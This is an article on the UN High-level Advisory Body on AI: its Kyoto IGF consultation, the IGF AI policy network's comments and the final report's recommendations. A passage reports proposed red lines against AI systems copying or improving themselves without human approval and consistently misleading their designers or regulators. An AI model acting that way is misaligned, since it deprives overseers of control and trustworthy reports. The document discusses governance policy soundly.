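# The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI and its consultations at the Internet Governance Forum

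## The Advisory Body, the Forum and the order of events

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Body) was a group of 39 experts whom UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened on 26 October 2023 to advise on the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI). It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF, or the Forum) is the UN's yearly open meeting on internet policy. At the Forum's Kyoto meeting in October 2023, shortly before the Body was convened, the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Tech Envoy's office) held a consultation on the Body's upcoming work. In March 2024, the Forum's network on AI policy sent written comments on the interim report. The Forum next met in Riyadh in December 2024, three months after the final report was published, so neither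 annual meeting had a draft to discuss.

### The Advisory Body

Guterres first announced plans for an advisory body on AI in 2020, in the UN's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, which followed up on the work of an earlier expert panel on digital policy. The body would be made up of member states, UN entities, companies, academic institutions and civil society groups. It would give guidance and could also serve as a permanent place to exchange good practice and views on standards. The group he convened three years later was instead made up of individuals, and its main job was to write two reports by fixed dates.

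The call for members opened on 9 August 2023, when the Tech Envoy's office emailed people who had registered for an earlier UN consultation on AI. Nominations, including self-nominations, were due by 31 August. Within a day, Moreira (2023), in *UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body*, forwarded the email to the mailing list of the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition, one of the volunteer groups that work under the Forum between its meetings. On the web page for the call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the UN promised a membership balanced by region, gender, age and discipline. It also invited short papers on the main issues in global AI governance, current efforts and possible models, as background for the Body's first meeting. These were due by 30 September, before the office went to Kyoto.

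Civil society organisations objected to the speed of the process. Global Partners Digital's *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an open letter to Tech Envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, lists 28 signatories, including the Internet Governance Caucus and the Bangladesh Internet Governance Forum. They argued that three weeks was too short for a joint nomination, because civil society groups first have to form a committee, run an internal call and review the names. They wanted six more weeks, published selection criteria, publication of the nominations afterwards, and a guarantee of civil society seats. The Roadmap had listed civil society groups among the future body's members, but the call for nominations said only that nominees "may include" experts from civil society. The window closed on 31 August as planned. Civil society did get seats, one of which went to Nighat Dad,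 who ran the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan.

The UN counted over 2,000 nominations. Guterres chose the members from the public call and from names that member states put forward. According to the UN's *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a project document for the Body's funding, the Tech Envoy's office ran the selection jointly with the UN human rights office, and the Body had 20 women and 19 men. They came from 33 countries. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company, Alphabet. The full list, the UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), includes the chief technology officer of OpenAI, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and a Franciscan friar who lectured at the Gregorian University. The only entry that mentions the Forum is that of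 Mohamed Farahat, an Egyptian legal consultant who was vice-chair of the advisory group for the North African regional IGF.

All 39 members served in a personal capacity and did not represent their governments or employers. The UN's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), describes its text as a majority consensus and says that no member has to endorse every point.

A small, donor-funded secretariat in the Tech Envoy's office supported the Body. About three quarters of its first budget of $357,581 paid to bring members to New York for a meeting on 7–8 December 2023. The same office had run the call for members and held the Kyoto consultation, both of which were supposed to benefit the Body. Gill also sat on the Body; the terms of reference provided for 38 members and a "member Secretary", and his name brings the list to 39. Remarks by most speakers in Kyoto were most likely to reach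 the members through this office.

The terms of reference, which the UN reprinted as an annex to the final report, do not name the Forum, but several of them are relevant to it. The Body had to "engage and consult widely" with governments, the private sector, academia, civil society and international organisations. The Forum also counts the technical community as a group, which consists of the engineers and organisations that keep the internet's standards and addresses working. The Body was to use existing platforms and partners, and to avoid duplicating forums and processes that already dealt with AI. It was to base its second report on feedback to the first.

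It is doubtful how far these terms bound anyone. The Forum was already a platform where people discussed AI, and "AI and emerging technologies" was one of the eight themes of its Kyoto meeting. Yet the terms give no test for duplication, and the same document that warned against duplication allowed the second report to make detailed recommendations for a new international agency. The duty to use feedback was also weaker in practice than in the written terms. eTrade for all's *Interim Report*, a notice that passed on the Body's call for comments, told respondents that their submissions "may be considered" in drafting the final report. The project document lists partners the secretariat meant to approach, such as the G7's AI process, the World Economic Forum, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union. These lists do not include the Forum, though they are open-ended.

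The Body consulted widely. IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* reports more than 50 consultation sessions, 18 "deep dives" on single subjects, and written submissions from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. The final report's list of engagements in 2024 covers January to May and includes Davos, the G7, the G20 and a visit to Silicon Valley. The only listed event with "Internet Governance Forum" in its name is the Russian national forum, on 9 April. The global Forum held no annual meeting in those months.

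### The Internet Governance Forum

The Forum comes from the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. In the Tunis Agenda of 18 November 2005, governments asked the Secretary-General to convene a new forum for "multi-stakeholder policy dialogue". In UN usage, "multi-stakeholder" means that companies, civil society, academics and technical experts take part alongside states. The Forum's first meeting opened in Athens in October 2006.

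The Tunis Agenda, adopted by the World Summit on the Information Society, explains why the Forum does not take decisions. Governments accepted that the existing arrangements for running the internet, led day to day by the private sector, had worked well. Many also wanted a larger say in public policy, so the Agenda called for a separate process for that, named "enhanced cooperation", and made the Forum a place for discussion. Three of the twelve items in the Forum's mandate suit a subject like AI: to discuss issues that fall within no existing body's scope, to interface with intergovernmental organisations on matters under their purview, and to identify emerging issues and bring them to the attention of the relevant bodies. The Forum may make recommendations "where appropriate", but the Agenda sets out no procedure for adopting them. A later paragraph says it has no oversight function and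 calls it a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process".

Each annual meeting of the Forum ends with "messages", short statements of points raised in the sessions, grouped by theme. Nobody votes on them, and no government has to act on them. An advisory body such as Guterres's could use or ignore them.

The Forum has no fixed membership, and anyone may register. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Summary* (2023) gives 11,145 registrations for Kyoto, with 6,279 people attending in person and over 3,000 online, across 355 sessions. The private sector accounted for 37 per cent, civil society for 24, governments for 16 and the technical community for 14. By region, 57 per cent came from Asia and the Pacific, 8 per cent from Africa and 7 per cent from Latin America and the Caribbean. Much of this regional imbalance presumably reflects the venue, but it still limits how well a consultation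 at the meeting could represent the regions that AI governance had so far left out, which the UN wanted the Body to speak for.

Within the UN, the Forum and the Body belonged to different offices. The Department of Economic and Social Affairs administers the Forum's secretariat, and a Multistakeholder Advisory Group, whose members the Secretary-General appoints, draws up the programme of each meeting. According to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, the UN renewed the Forum's mandate in 2010 and 2015 and made it permanent only in December 2025, so the mandate was due for review throughout the Body's existence. Not everyone welcomed the permanent mandate, as the title of the Internet Governance Project's *WSIS+20 The UN Swallows the IGF* (2025) indicates.

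Since 2022 the Forum has also had a Leadership Panel, which originated in the same Roadmap in which Guterres promised the AI body. Among ideas for making the Forum more relevant, he had endorsed a high-level group that would address urgent issues and relay the Forum's recommendations to where states make decisions. UN News (2022) described a more modest task for the Panel, whose members would address strategic and urgent issues, highlight the Forum's discussions and point to possible follow-up. The Secretary-General appoints them for two-year terms from government, business, civil society and the technical community, and also names some prominent individuals. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Leadership Panel Members* lists Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols, as chair and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, as vice-chair.

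Between annual meetings, smaller groups continue the work, and the main one for AI is the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI). The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* defines it as an open, multistakeholder platform that identifies good practices and develops practical actions for AI governance. Anyone can join its mailing list and meetings, and a working group drawn from different stakeholder groups and regions leads it. The network writes policy briefs and responds to UN consultations.

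PNAI started in May 2023. In its first five months it held seven open online meetings, with about 60 people at each, and heard eight invited speakers from bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO. Four sub-groups drafted a report on how national and international AI rules can work together, on AI in relation to gender and race, and on AI and the environment. The wider Forum community commented on the draft in September, and the network discussed the report in Kyoto. By the time the Body asked for comments on its own interim report, PNAI already had a text and a group used to drafting together. But its meetings were much smaller than the Kyoto Forum, for which eleven thousand people registered, so a PNAI submission carries the authority of those who wrote it more than that of the whole Forum.

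### Timeline, October 2023 to December 2024

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–12 October 2023 | The Forum holds its 18th annual meeting in Kyoto; the Tech Envoy's office consults there |
| 26 October 2023 | Guterres convenes the Body |
| 27 October 2023 | Date set for the Body's first meeting |
| December 2023 | The Body publishes its interim report |
| March 2024 | PNAI sends its written comments |
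| 31 March 2024 | Deadline for online comments on the interim report |
| 19 September 2024 | The Body launches its final report |
| 22 September 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact |
| 15–19 December 2024 | The Forum holds its 19th annual meeting in Riyadh |

Outside events determined most of these dates. The UN (2023) announced that the Body would make its final recommendations by summer 2024, ahead of the Summit of the Future, a meeting of world leaders planned for that September. Member states were preparing the Global Digital Compact, their agreement on digital cooperation, for the same summit. According to the UN (2025), the General Assembly adopted the Compact in resolution 79/1 on 22 September, three days after the Body's final report came out. The report was due on 31 August under the Body's terms of reference, so it was almost three weeks late.

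The Forum's calendar did not match the Body's. The Kyoto meeting closed two weeks before the Body existed and more than five weeks after nominations had ended. IISD's *Internet Governance Forum Pivots to Global Digital Compact* quotes Guterres as telling the meeting that he was "appointing" the Body, so participants knew it was coming, but they had no members to address and no text to criticise. The nine months between the interim and final reports, when comments could still have changed the wording, fell entirely between two annual meetings. During that period, the Forum's global network could comment only in writing, through an online form in English. By the time delegates reached Riyadh, the twelve months for which Guterres had convened the Body had also ended.

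## Kyoto, October 2023: consulting before the Body was appointed

### The Secretary-General's message

In *Secretary-General's video message to the Internet Governance Forum*, Guterres (2023) told the opening session in Kyoto on 9 October that he was appointing an advisory body on AI "to help advance the search for concrete governance solutions". It would give preliminary recommendations by the end of the year. The announcement was one sentence in a short speech about connecting the 2.6 billion people still offline, closing gaps in digital governance and protecting human rights. Guterres asked the Forum for "critical input" to the UN's collective efforts but did not ask for advice on the Body in particular or mention the session that the Tech Envoy's office would hold the next day.

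The high-level panel that followed was about a separate initiative, the Hiroshima AI process, through which the G7 countries were drafting principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Japan's communications minister, Junji Suzuki, outlined the draft and asked for opinions on it. According to the captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *Opening Session* (2023), the only panellist to mention the Body was Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union, who expected its recommendations to feed into the Global Digital Compact.

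### Open Forum #78

The Tech Envoy's office held its session, Open Forum #78, at 1.30 p.m. on 10 October. The UN human rights office and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, helped organise the session, which was scheduled for 60 minutes. The programme entry, the Internet Governance Forum's *Open Forum #78 AI Regulation and Governance at the Multilateral Level* (2023), gives the aim as discussing the current state of AI governance among states and international organisations and finding opportunities for them to coordinate. The organisers planned a panel followed by questions, with an online moderator and web forms for remote participants. They promised to share the outcomes with "relevant UN bodies and international organizations" to inform their work on AI. The entry does not mention the Body, so people choosing sessions from the programme could not tell that this was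 the place to comment on the Body.

Both transcripts of the session garble names. The Internet Governance Forum's own captions attribute the speech by UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos to Laura Goodwin. Digital Watch's transcript, *DC-Sustainability Data, Access & Transparency* (2023), has the title of an unrelated session about news and gives the name of 'Gbenga Sesan, the Nigerian head of the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, as "Bengus Hassan".

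Amandeep Singh Gill, the Tech Envoy, spoke first, for about six minutes. He said the Body was being formed "as we speak" from about 1,800 nominations, a lower figure than the UN later gave. It would give a "credible and independent assessment of AI risks" and offer governments options for global governance. Gill argued that political and economic interests often drive discussions of risk, and that an issue concerning all humanity belonged in the UN, where every country has a seat. The Body would also assess how AI could speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.

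Gill then explained that the interim report was due by the end of 2023 to give the people drafting the Global Digital Compact expert material on AI. Talks on the Compact would restart early in 2024 and move into negotiation. Wider consultation would follow the interim report. His list of initiatives the Body could consult included the G7 process, the UK's AI summit and the work of UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, but not the Forum.

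This timetable was not open for discussion in Kyoto. Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #129* (2023) had already reported it on 25 September, based on an interview with Gill, along with his view that a new UN agency was the answer for steering AI. The audience could still suggest what the Body should look at. But Gill, the only person on the platform who would later sit on the Body, left before the questions began, and his colleague Quintin Chou-Lambert took his place.

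### What the panel proposed

Peggy Hicks, a director at the UN human rights office, chaired the panel and also urged governments to separate the problems they already knew how to handle from those that needed new thinking. She said that recommendations on safeguards already existed for AI in policing and mass surveillance, and states only had to apply them. For generative AI, she wanted quick action on deepfakes, marking AI-made images and disclosing the data used to train large language models. She said that some "red lines" already existed and should become part of global standards, though she did not list them.

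Hicks thought a treaty would not help because it would take too long and be out of date by the time it arrived. She proposed a piecemeal approach instead, in which an authoritative observatory would monitor AI and collect credible reports of incidents, UN bodies would issue guidance, and countries would get help in applying it. She conceded that the UN could not yet compel states to do any of this, but hoped they would adopt good practice as the guidance accumulated. The one thing she wanted made binding was companies' voluntary promise to label AI-generated content.

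Owen Larter, director of public policy in Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, looked to existing institutions for models, first to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency through which almost every country takes part in setting safety and security standards for aviation. AI standards could work the same way, with countries writing them together and national governments putting them into effect. This model is hard to reconcile with Hicks's objection to treaties, since a treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, established the aviation agency. Nobody in the session asked how states could get the same result without a treaty.

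Larter cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had built a consensus from evidence and then taken it to the public, as a model for reaching agreement on risk. The Body later recommended a scientific panel on AI, but the comparison was a common one, and Clara Neppel of IEEE, the engineers' association, also made it in another Kyoto session that afternoon. Larter's third proposal was public investment in computing power, data and models, so that researchers around the world could study AI systems and develop tests for them. He also wanted a sustained global conversation that included the Global South, and called the Forum's work a good start.

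Ramos, UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, joined online. She spoke mainly about the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted two years earlier. Forty countries were applying it, using one tool to assess a country's readiness to govern AI and another to assess a system's ethical impact. The recommendation rules out legal personality for AI, so that a person is always liable when something goes wrong. Her "bottom line" was that developers of major AI systems should assess the effects on ethics and human rights before release, which she said had not happened with ChatGPT.

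Sesan, a member of the Forum's Leadership Panel, began with the previous day's opening session. During the AI panel, someone sitting behind him had pointed out the lack of diversity on stage. The panel included officials from Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore, but nobody from an African government or organisation. Sesan thought that a more varied panel could easily be tokenism, and that diversity mattered more in research and in the design of models. He described trying a demonstration of a project that guessed people's origins from their speech. It placed him on the wrong continent and judged him to be angry, when he was only speaking as loudly as Nigerians usually do. He said one country was already using the project to decide whom to arrest over prank calls.

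Sesan's other two points were about ethics and data protection. He said competition between AI companies had become "a race literally without rules", but existing human rights frameworks could supply the ethics. He also said many African countries were planning large biometric and AI projects without a data protection law. He was wary of regulators too, because some governments had used data protection rules to gain control instead of setting standards, and one had banned cryptocurrency before it understood the technology. He preferred trial schemes that let developers experiment within set limits, and he wanted global rules to build on existing processes, including the Forum.

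### Questions from the floor

Four people asked questions. A Brazilian consultant to the Global Index on Responsible AI had heard demands in every AI session for regulation to be global and for it to come immediately, and she asked how to reconcile the two. A Sri Lankan lawyer asked whether companies that released AI without examining its effects on human rights could face fines like those under the EU's data protection law. Yves Poullet, vice-chair of UNESCO's Information for All Programme, said that everyone already agreed on the ethical values and that the difficulty was checking whether a particular system met them. He wanted legislation to require companies to carry out ethical assessments involving people from several disciplines and possibly customers.

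On speed, Ramos and Larter both said that national rules did not have to be identical as long as they could work together. Larter suggested common standards for evaluating AI systems that each country could apply in its own way. The idea of fines got less of a response. Ramos spoke of compensation for harm, and Larter said that existing laws, such as those against discrimination in lending, should apply whether or not a lender used AI. Hicks agreed but said that people cannot sue over discrimination by a system if they cannot find out how it works.

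The speakers disagreed about compulsory assessment but did not explore the disagreement. Larter called impact assessments "a great thought" and described Microsoft's own, which product teams must complete for every high-risk system. The company had published its template. Ramos wanted an assessment before release, and Poullet wanted the law to require one. Larter did not say whether Microsoft would accept such a law, and nobody pressed him as time ran out.

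The last questioner was Tom Barraclough of the Brainbox Institute, a think tank. He asked whether AI rules should make companies and governments fund the groups expected to hold AI systems to account, since transparency is of little use if those groups have no staff. He also asked what advocates should do if states' support for human rights was declining, as he had been told.

Chou-Lambert answered that a global agreement needs the consent of 193 countries, so a slower process that more of them want to join could finish sooner. He supported this with a word count of submissions to the Global Digital Compact. According to Digital Watch's transcript, some groups from the Global North had mentioned human rights up to 15 times for every mention of the digital divide, while some from the Global South had mentioned the divide several times and human rights not at all. He proposed giving more weight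 to the economic, social and cultural rights in Articles 22 to 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as work, education and an adequate standard of living. He also wanted AI governance to include taxes, trade policy, subsidies and prizes. He added that Guterres had sought members from many disciplines, including anthropology, so that the Body would consider effects on whole societies.

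The word count is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Chou-Lambert did not name the groups or give totals, and the submissions were about digital policy in general. A government that writes about schools and jobs may also care about human rights without using the phrase. Still, only Chou-Lambert addressed why some states might refuse to join a global scheme, which partly answered Barraclough's second question. Hicks gave only a general reply to Barraclough's first question, about money for watchdogs, saying in closing that those profiting from AI should help pay for public goods such as computing for researchers.

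### Arisa Ema and the main session on AI

At least one other future member of the Body, Arisa Ema, spoke in Kyoto. Ema, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo who also sat on the Japanese government's AI Strategy Council, moderated the opening day's AI panel. She then spoke in the main session on AI, which began 45 minutes after Open Forum #78 ended. One question listed in the Internet Governance Forum's *Main Session on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is how the Forum could act as an intermediary in creating a global framework for AI.

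Ema talked about how different national systems could work together. A Japanese start-up might build a service on an American model, and its users would not know who had made the model. Laws also differ, and Japan relied on non-binding guidelines backed by companies' concern for their reputation. She therefore wanted countries and companies to show each other how they assess risk and to compare actual cases. The same facial recognition system, for instance, poses different risks at an airport and at the entrance to an office building. She also expected the Forum to be open to everyone and to offer the chance to work out next steps informally, over lunch or tea, according to the session captions (Internet Governance Forum, *AI that We Want*, 2023).

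She had also co-organised a smaller session, the Internet Governance Forum's *Town Hall #105 Resilient and Responsible AI* (2023), on crises in which AI systems, physical systems and people interact unpredictably. Its speakers included two wheelchair users who operate avatar robots. Ema did not mention the Body in the main session, but she became a member sixteen days later and could draw on what she had heard in Kyoto.

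In the main session, a young woman from Nepal's youth IGF doubted that gatherings like this one had much effect, saying that intergovernmental bodies, rather than open forums, shape policy. Seth Center, a US State Department envoy, disagreed. He said that democracies make policy by listening to outsiders, and gave the example of the US government's risk management framework for AI, which had gone through more than 240 consultations over 18 months.

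### The session as a consultation

Open Forum #78 lasted one hour, and the four questioners spoke for about six minutes of it, judging by the length of the transcripts. All four already worked on or studied AI policy. The captions include no questions from online participants and nothing from the diplomats leading the Compact talks, although they were in the room and the moderator had invited them to speak. Thobekile Matimbe, who spoke in the main session, said that visa problems had kept several colleagues from coming to Kyoto. She and Sesan both worked for Paradigm Initiative, so one organisation provided the African civil society speaker in both sessions.

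Much of the panel's advice came from institutions that the Tech Envoy's office could hear from at any time. Hicks and Ramos were UN colleagues, and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, would soon be a member of the Body. Ramos and Larter both spent part of their time on tools their organisations had already published. Diplo's *IGF 2023* (2023), a daily newsletter from the meeting, had described the same habit on the opening day, when speakers promoted existing initiatives and repeated familiar points, leaving less room for new ideas. The points the office was less likely to have heard elsewhere came from Sesan and the floor, particularly Barraclough's question about who pays for oversight.

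An early session has the advantage that nobody has yet committed to a text. The Tech Envoy's office could learn which subjects people thought the Body should take up and where they disagreed, but not how much support any proposal had, because nobody voted. The office could have followed up in writing on the disagreement over compulsory assessment, but the organisers did not ask for written comments during the session.

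The Tech Envoy's office also left the Body little to read about Open Forum #78. The main session's page has a report with takeaways and calls to action. The Internet Governance Forum's page for the open forum names a rapporteur from the office but has no report, so it is unclear what, if anything, the office passed on. The nearest substitute is an automated summary published by Digital Watch. Because the transcript labels Chou-Lambert, who was from the UN, as "Audience", the summary wrongly presents his case for developing global standards slowly as the audience's view. Members of the public had asked how to get rules quickly.

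## From the interim to the final report: what the Forum's network asked for and what the text says

### The interim report

The Body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, eight weeks after Guterres convened it. Its members agreed that AI had a "global governance deficit". A few companies in a few countries developed the technology and earned most of the rewards, while national rules applied only within each country's borders. The members set out principles for any new institution and the functions that one or more institutions would have to perform, but left the form of those institutions to the final report.

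The UN's interim report sets out five principles for AI governance. Governance should include and benefit everyone. It should serve the public interest, which the Body thought companies could not secure by regulating themselves. It should develop alongside rules on data and promote shared pools of data for public use. It should be universal and networked, with governments and other stakeholders working together. It should rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and other commitments states have already made, such as the Sustainable Development Goals.

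The seven functions run from those that need the least institutional power to those that need the most:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading, through an independent group of experts similar to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.
2. Make national and regional rules work together, under a global framework endorsed at the UN.
3. Develop and align standards for safety and risk management.
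4. Help people develop and use AI for economic and social benefit, for example by making it easier to test systems across borders.
5. Share talent, computing power and data internationally.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses.
7. Hold governments and companies to account under agreed norms, some of which might have to be binding.

The Body estimated that regular scientific assessments could start within six to twelve months, but that enforcement and verification would take more than three years to set up.

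The interim report does not mention the Forum, although the Body wanted to use existing institutions. It named UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as UN forums that could help make national rules compatible. It also reviewed eleven institutions for lessons. Its examples of how to engage different stakeholders were the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers sit alongside governments, and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names. Most of the eleven set standards, enforce rules or run technical systems. The Forum does none of these, which may explain why the Body left it out. But the Body also divided the functions into 15 smaller tasks, and one of them was to bring stakeholders together regularly to compare AI policies and learn from each other, which the Forum was already doing every year.

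The Body ended its interim report with sample questions for the consultation. It asked whether shared computing power, common standards for labelling and testing data, and joint doctoral programmes would help more countries to develop AI. It asked what should trigger a "red line", a limit that nobody may cross, and who would enforce it. It also asked about the principles and functions, the best structure for carrying them out, and how to pay for it. The Body asked how industry could best take part in international governance, but did not ask the same about civil society or the technical community.

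### How the Body gathered comments

In the United Nations press release for the launch, *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), co-chair Carme Artigas said the members were "eager to see what the world has to say". Anyone could comment through an online form until 31 March 2024. The final report does not list the written submissions, but a one-page box summarises the feedback by type of respondent, such as governments, companies and academics, without naming individual respondents.

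Members of the Body and staff of the Tech Envoy's office also attended meetings. Annex C of the final report lists 47 engagements, including 15 in Europe and two in Africa. Others were global or online. The only IGF event listed, the Russian national forum, took place nine days after the online form closed. The annex gives only the name, date and region of each event, not who represented the Body or what advice they heard.

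More than 500 experts took part in the "deep dives". The main text gives the number of sessions as 18, while Annex D lists 19 between 29 March and 24 May. Three were on peace and security, two on agriculture, two on standards and one on religion. None was about internet governance or the design of international institutions.

The Tech Envoy's office also ran two surveys for the Body. In May, 348 experts from 68 countries rated the risks of AI, and in August 121 experts from 38 countries rated its benefits. The office invited mainly its own contacts and those of the Body's members. The second survey closed on 21 August, ten days before the final report was due, so it can hardly have shaped the recommendations. The online form was the only channel clearly open to people the Body did not already know.

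### The Policy Network's submission

The Forum's Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) replied through the form. Its *Input to the UN AI Advisory Body's Open Consultation* (2024) follows the headings of the interim report and makes its boldest proposals in the part about risks, where it calls for four red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that kill people or cause serious losses. Finally, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

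These red lines mostly limit what a system is able to do, not just what people do with it. Enforcing them would therefore require testing a model's abilities, ideally before release. PNAI proposed impact assessments for this purpose, along with a public global "denylist" of people and organisations that had crossed a line. It also wanted a global system for recalling "contaminated" large models, which could return to the market only after an independent agency had tested them. PNAI did not define contamination or name an authority to order recalls.

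Under institutional functions, PNAI called for an international governance body with representatives of government, academia, the private sector and civil society to set global standards, including for independent audits of AI systems. Developers could deploy a system only after it had passed an ethical and social impact assessment. Much of the body's money would come from levies on AI companies, in proportion to their computing resources and market presence, with independent oversight to stop the companies from controlling their regulator. One of PNAI's two models for this funding was the International Air Transport Association, a strange choice for a body meant to be independent of industry, because the association is the airlines' trade group.

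The submission does not settle whether the world needs a new institution. Soon after calling for one, PNAI suggested building the necessary functions on existing structures, such as the framework of the World Summit on the Information Society, which had produced the Forum. In its closing comments, it presented a new central institution and stronger existing ones as alternatives, and argued mainly for the second. It favoured a "regulation complex", in which organisations such as UNESCO, the ITU, the World Health Organization and the OECD would negotiate who does what. No outside authority could impose coordination, and the network would depend on its participants' commitment.

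The two positions are partly compatible, since a small new body could write standards and leave existing agencies to apply them. But recalls, a denylist and a ban on deploying unassessed systems all require power over companies, which a network of willing participants does not have. The contradiction may result from joint drafting. The Body could have cited the submission either for or against an agency.

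PNAI's request about the Forum is the last item in a list of steps for making AI rules work together. PNAI asked the UN to "uphold and strengthen" the Forum process, including its regional initiatives and PNAI itself, and to teach participants how to influence policy. It did not ask for a budget, a new mandate or a formal link between the Forum and the proposed governance body. PNAI's list of organisations that should coordinate their work on AI also does not include the Forum.

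The Association for Progressive Communications (2024), an international network of civil society groups, took a clearer position on institutions in *APC's feedback to the interim report of the UN Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. It agreed that a dedicated UN organ for AI could be useful, but worried about "more bureaucracy" and tight budgets. It said that existing UN bodies already did related work and fell short mostly because they lacked money and political commitment. It argued that "another layer of governance" would spread resources more thinly and create legal uncertainty unless the UN dealt with those problems first. This is a good argument, because a new agency would depend on the same governments for money and support. The association suggested giving some of the functions to existing bodies, though it did not name the Forum as one of them. It also wanted stakeholder participation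 built in, rather than left as a general aim. Its feedback is dated May 2024, after the deadline for the online form.

### The final report

In the final report, the Body argued that existing efforts left three gaps: many countries had no part in them, the various initiatives did not coordinate, and promises often led to no action. It looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries were party to all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none. The Body made seven recommendations:

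1. An independent scientific panel, starting with 30 to 50 experts, that would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, held twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, for governments and other stakeholders.
3. A standards exchange, which would keep a register of definitions and standards and look for gaps.
4. A network of training centres that would share expertise, computing power and data.
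5. A global fund to help countries that could not otherwise afford these resources.
6. A global framework for the data used to train AI, with common definitions and principles.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six.

The Body decided not to recommend a new international agency for now, although its terms of reference had allowed for one. Some respondents had asked for an organisation with "muscle and teeth". Others pointed out that monitoring and enforcement would first need treaties, and the Body found that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It named developments that might justify a stronger institution later, such as AI systems that nobody could control or signs of "superintelligence".

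### The Forum in the final report

The Forum's name appears six times in the roughly 100 pages of the UN's final report, including its notes and annexes. One mention is in Annex C, in connection with the Russian event. Another is in paragraph 55, where the Body described efforts to bring the public and private sectors together, including in "discussion arenas such as the Internet Governance Forum".

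The other four all concern the proposed policy dialogue. In paragraph xxxii of the summary, the Body wrote that engagement with stakeholders "could leverage" existing meetings in addition to the formal dialogue, and gave as examples the ITU's AI for Good meeting, the Forum's annual meeting, UNESCO's forum on AI ethics and eWeek, which is run by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Paragraph 108(d) repeats the list and adds that these meetings would be open to representatives of all member states on a voluntary basis. Footnotes 5 and 29, which are almost identical, match parts of the UN system with subjects they could bring to the dialogue, such as standards for the ITU, ethics for UNESCO and accountability for the UN human rights office. The Forum's entry is "multi-stakeholder engagement and dialogue", so the Body valued it for the people it brings together and did not assign it a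 subject.

None of these passages gives the Forum a definite task. The Body did not explain how a discussion at the Forum would reach the governments in the formal dialogue, and it did not suggest any extra money. The Forum is missing from the diagram of the UN's proposed role in AI governance, although the diagram is marked as incomplete. For the new AI office, the Body proposed a steering committee led jointly with the ITU, UNESCO, UNCTAD and other relevant UN entities. It named the three agencies that run the other three meetings on the list, but not the department that administers the Forum.

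In paragraph 109, the Body argued that the UN needed a new dialogue because it had "no mandated institutionalized dialogue on AI governance" that matched the Body's "reliably inclusive" vision, and because similar processes were mostly regional or limited to certain countries. The Forum is global, open to everyone and mandated by the UN, and it had made AI one of its main themes in Kyoto. However, its mandate is for internet governance, and it does not guarantee that governments will attend. The Body seems to have meant mainly the inclusion of states, since it wanted a dialogue in which all of them could share good practice, drawing on the expertise of stakeholders. If so, it was right that the UN had no such dialogue, but it never discussed whether the UN could have adapted the Forum for this purpose.

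### Requests and results

The table compares the main requests made in Kyoto and in the written feedback with the final report.

| Request | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A scientific panel like the one on climate change | Larter | Adopted |
| Shared computing power and data | Larter, PNAI | Adopted, through the network of centres and the fund |
| National rules that work together | Ema, Ramos, Larter, PNAI | Adopted as an aim of the policy dialogue |
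| An observatory for AI incidents | Hicks | Partly adopted: states could report incidents voluntarily in the dialogue |
| International standards and certification | PNAI | Partly adopted: a standards exchange, but no certification |
| Use of existing bodies and processes | Sesan, PNAI, Association for Progressive Communications | Partly adopted: a small office using existing UN staff where possible, but also several new structures |
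| A stronger Forum | PNAI | Partly adopted: a possible venue, with no new task or money |
| Binding rules on labelling AI-made content | Hicks | Partly adopted: a box on the deep dives favours binding commitments, but there is no recommendation |
| Red lines | Hicks, PNAI | Deferred, except for autonomous weapons |
| A governance body with power over companies | PNAI | Deferred |
| Compulsory assessment before release | Poullet, PNAI | Absent from the recommendations |
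| Independent audits of AI systems | PNAI | Absent from the recommendations |
| Recall of faulty models and a denylist | PNAI | Absent |
| Levies on AI companies | PNAI | Absent: the fund would rely on contributions |
| Money for groups that hold AI systems to account | Barraclough | Absent |

The Body went little further on red lines than its own question. It wrote that limits like the ban on human cloning "may one day be needed" in AI research, and that they would work only if countries everywhere accepted them and someone monitored compliance. It suggested that the policy dialogue could debate a ban on developing uncontrollable systems. The only red line it firmly called for was against AI weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, a position it had already taken in the interim report, before PNAI wrote to it.

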